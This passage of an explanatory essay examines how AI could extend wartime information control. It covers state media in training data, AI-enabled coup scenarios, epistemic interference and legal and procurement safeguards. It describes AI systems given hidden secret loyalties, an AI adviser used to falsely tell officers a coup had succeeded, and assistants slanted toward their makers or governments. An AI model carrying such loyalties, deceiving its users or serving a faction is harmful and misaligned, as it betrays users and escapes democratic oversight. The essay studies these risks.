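The company audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, who worked on the study, later tested newer models and found that they completed phrases from Chinese state media from memory much more often than the older ones. This shows that the material is still in the training data, though a model that has memorized a slogan may not favor its message when answering questions.

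State media probably influences AI answers most in languages with few other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gathers 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and finds that they make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. People who ask an assistant questions in Uyghur may therefore get answers that rely heavily on media from the state they most need independent information about.

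AI models could let the effects of wartime censorship outlast the war without any office or law to enforce it. If a government merges the television news and closes critical outlets for four years, the surviving record of those years will be disproportionately official. Models trained on that record could repeat its version of the war long after the government has lifted the controls. Nobody has tested this for a wartime democracy, and Ukraine's many independent websites would weaken the effect there.

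It is unclear how much a slanted assistant would change users' opinions. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion found little effect, but it added arguments to conversations and did not remove facts. An assistant that left out a corruption scandal would act more like a censor, and the effect would depend on whether users heard about the scandal elsewhere.

### Whose public was the target

| Use of AI | Aimed at the home public? | Built for a war? |
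|---|---|---|
| DC Weekly, 2023 | No, at Americans | Served Russia's war in Ukraine |
| Automated censorship on Chinese platforms | Yes | No |
| GoLaxy, from 2020 | Partly, in Hong Kong | No |
| Chinese "cyber special operations", reported in 2026 | Partly, at critics in China | No |
| Chinese rules for AI assistants | Yes | No |
| State media in training data | Both, often as a side effect | No |

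The clearest cases of a government using AI on its own public come from a state that was already an autocracy and was not at war. The table contains no case of a democracy that built an AI system for wartime information control and then used it on its own voters. This is limited reassurance, because the technology has been good enough for only a few years and the press usually takes years to uncover such operations.

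China's case also runs opposite to the boomerang effect. *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund essay on the companies that sell influence campaigns to the Chinese state, traces the industry to work on opinion inside China. The methods then spread to foreign audiences, so a government can learn to manage opinion at home without a war abroad.

### The case that AI could remove the need for cooperation

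Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Davidson and his colleagues wrote that this was far beyond the systems of the time. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers. They identify three developments that could change this:

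- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to one leader, so nobody in the chain of command would refuse an illegal order.
- Someone inside an AI company or a government could give systems a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden until that person used it.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them against everyone else.

In the argument, war is mainly a reason for haste. A military that feared defeat might deploy autonomous weapons without proper checks, and a head of state might use emergency powers to bring AI into government with little oversight. Under the same pressure, Ukraine merged its television news in a day.

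Persuasion plays a supporting role. It is one of several abilities, along with hacking and strategy, that a small group might monopolise. A president with exclusive access to a superhuman political adviser could run better campaigns, spread targeted disinformation and find legal ways around the courts. This resembles the entrenchment step of the wartime route, but with much stronger tools.

Information control has a different role in a sudden coup, where the plotters mainly need to influence other soldiers. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained this to the podcast host Daniel Filan using the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most try to join whichever side they expect to win. A general with a tenth of the army can therefore succeed if the rest believe that everyone else has already accepted the coup.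 This is why plotters traditionally seize the radio station. If most officers came to rely on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell them all at once that the coup had succeeded.

A false message of this kind would need to convince a few thousand people for a few hours, which is much easier than shifting a whole country's opinions for years. South Korea's failed martial law is consistent with this, since every soldier with a phone could see that parliament was resisting. A wartime system that could put one message on every channel would be more dangerous on such a night than one would guess from its ratings.

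Hadshar has also described a slower danger, which involves no coup. In Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, she calls it "epistemic interference": people gradually lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interest. Several things could cause it:

- Companies and governments keep their most important work secret.
- Events move too fast for people to follow without AI.
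- The AI advisers they rely on favour the companies that built them.
- Powerful groups run persuasion campaigns, including personal ones aimed at individual legislators.

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar gave the example of a country that still holds elections, but whose political parties use biased AI systems to choose the candidates. She thinks journalists and judges may matter more than the general public, because they would have to notice an abuse of power. Biased AI systems would produce some of the effects of wartime censorship, but parliament would have no censor's office to close.

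Hadshar says this is the least studied of the dangers she describes, and that it probably would not lead to an extreme concentration of power on its own. It is also hard to test, because people who could no longer see what was happening would not report this in a survey. A researcher could test part of it by giving journalists a slanted AI assistant and a fabricated archive of government records with a scandal planted in it, then measuring how often they still found the scandal.

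### Reasons to doubt that AI would complete the route

Rival models are the strongest check on AI persuasion. They can offset most of each other's effect, and the opposition does not need the best model to compete, because extra training can make even a small open model persuasive. This check fails if the government blocks rival models. Russia has already blocked several foreign messaging apps and social networks, and it could use the same filters to block foreign assistants. Even with a good model, the opposition would still need a way to reach voters.

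The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or especially effective outside experiments. Only about 1 percent of the content that social media users or platforms had flagged as misleading was AI-generated. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, even for governments, so cheaper writing helps less than one might expect. A wartime government is an exception if it already controls the channels, because writing is then a larger share of its total cost.

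Distrust may also protect people. Qureshi asked Hadshar why anyone would believe what an AI said about the powerful people who ran it. Hadshar replied that people believe much of what they read on the internet because they have developed habits for deciding which sites to trust. She accepted that if AI became obviously unreliable, people might stop using it, which would limit the harm. She worries about a bias too mild to make people give up a useful tool. Users of a slanted assistant would have fewer signs of bias than viewers of United News, who came to trust it less and could see who was on air and who was missing.

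AI companies can refuse to help, and sometimes their models do. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT declined, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The campaign went ahead anyway, and OpenAI got its evidence when the user later asked ChatGPT to help edit a report on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different companies' models at different stages, so one refusal seldom stops them.

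Companies find it harder to refuse their own government. In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic rejected a Pentagon demand to drop its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures. The dispute shows that a company can refuse in public and get a hearing in court, which a single censor or soldier rarely can. It also shows that a government with several suppliers can turn to another one the same day.

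The most serious objection is that force and money may matter more than information. In most of Forethought's scenarios, the decisive step is control of robots, drones or military networks, and persuasion only makes that step easier. Hadshar adds that if governments came to draw most of their revenue from AI companies, they would have less reason to keep ordinary taxpayers content. The historical cases also involved force and money. Turkey's government imprisoned its opponents, and Hungary's relied on friendly businessmen to buy the media. If this objection is right, automated police and armies deserve more attention than automated propaganda, although the two would reinforce each other, because police can arrest critics more easily if the public never hears of the arrests.

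### Safeguards for AI in wartime information control

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This leaves out an army's AI influence system, and probably a military censor's. But according to the Act's introductory text, a military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for another purpose, such as civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.

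The EU AI Act comes close to a legal rule against repurposing wartime systems without review, because it applies once a military system is put to civilian use. Suppose an EU country's army built a chatbot to counter enemy rumours, and the government kept it after the war to explain its policies. The government would have to tell people that they were talking to an AI. If the government intended the chatbot to influence how people voted, the chatbot would count as high-risk and require documentation, risk management and human oversight. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions and cause significant harm.

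A government can avoid the rule by continuing to claim a national security purpose, the justification Israel used to keep its ban on foreign broadcasters after the emergency ended. The Act would also allow much of the most effective persuasion. In experiments, the most persuasive systems made many factual claims in an open conversation, which is hard to call manipulation even when the selection is one-sided. The Act does not classify software that deletes posts as high-risk merely because it censors, so citizens would have to rely on constitutional protections for speech.

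Developers' usage policies cover some of what the Act leaves out. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models for censorship on behalf of a government or for state influence operations. OpenAI bans political campaigning and foreign or domestic election interference. The companies can enforce these rules only on systems they run. A government can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it on its own computers, where the developer cannot see how it is used. A company can also write an exception into a government contract, so the rules that apply to the army may differ from the published policy.

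Forethought recommends that governments write limits into their contracts, including a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. It also recommends that armies use systems from several independent suppliers to develop their AI, so that a secret loyalty in one company's system could not spread through the whole force. The Pentagon took a step in this direction in July 2025, when it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

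Splitting procurement protects a country from its suppliers better than it protects citizens from their government. A sole supplier that refused an abusive order could stop the work, but one of four can only delay it. Several suppliers would need to accept the same limits, and the law would need to prevent the government from buying elsewhere to avoid them. Hadshar raised a related problem with Qureshi. Audits that search models for secret loyalties make a corporate coup harder, but they might also remove a company's hidden means of stopping an abusive government. That is a poor reason to skip the audits, since a dishonest executive could use the same hidden switch.

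Parliaments could also pass laws to preserve the chance to refuse, requiring a named official to approve every wartime removal of a post, keep a record of each decision and let an independent judge inspect the records. In the invented example above, a country whose people post ten million messages a day would need 38 reviewers, so cost is not a serious objection. But reviewers who approve a machine's suggestions every ten seconds may stop thinking about them. The judge could test for this by secretly adding harmless messages to the queue and counting how many the reviewers delete.
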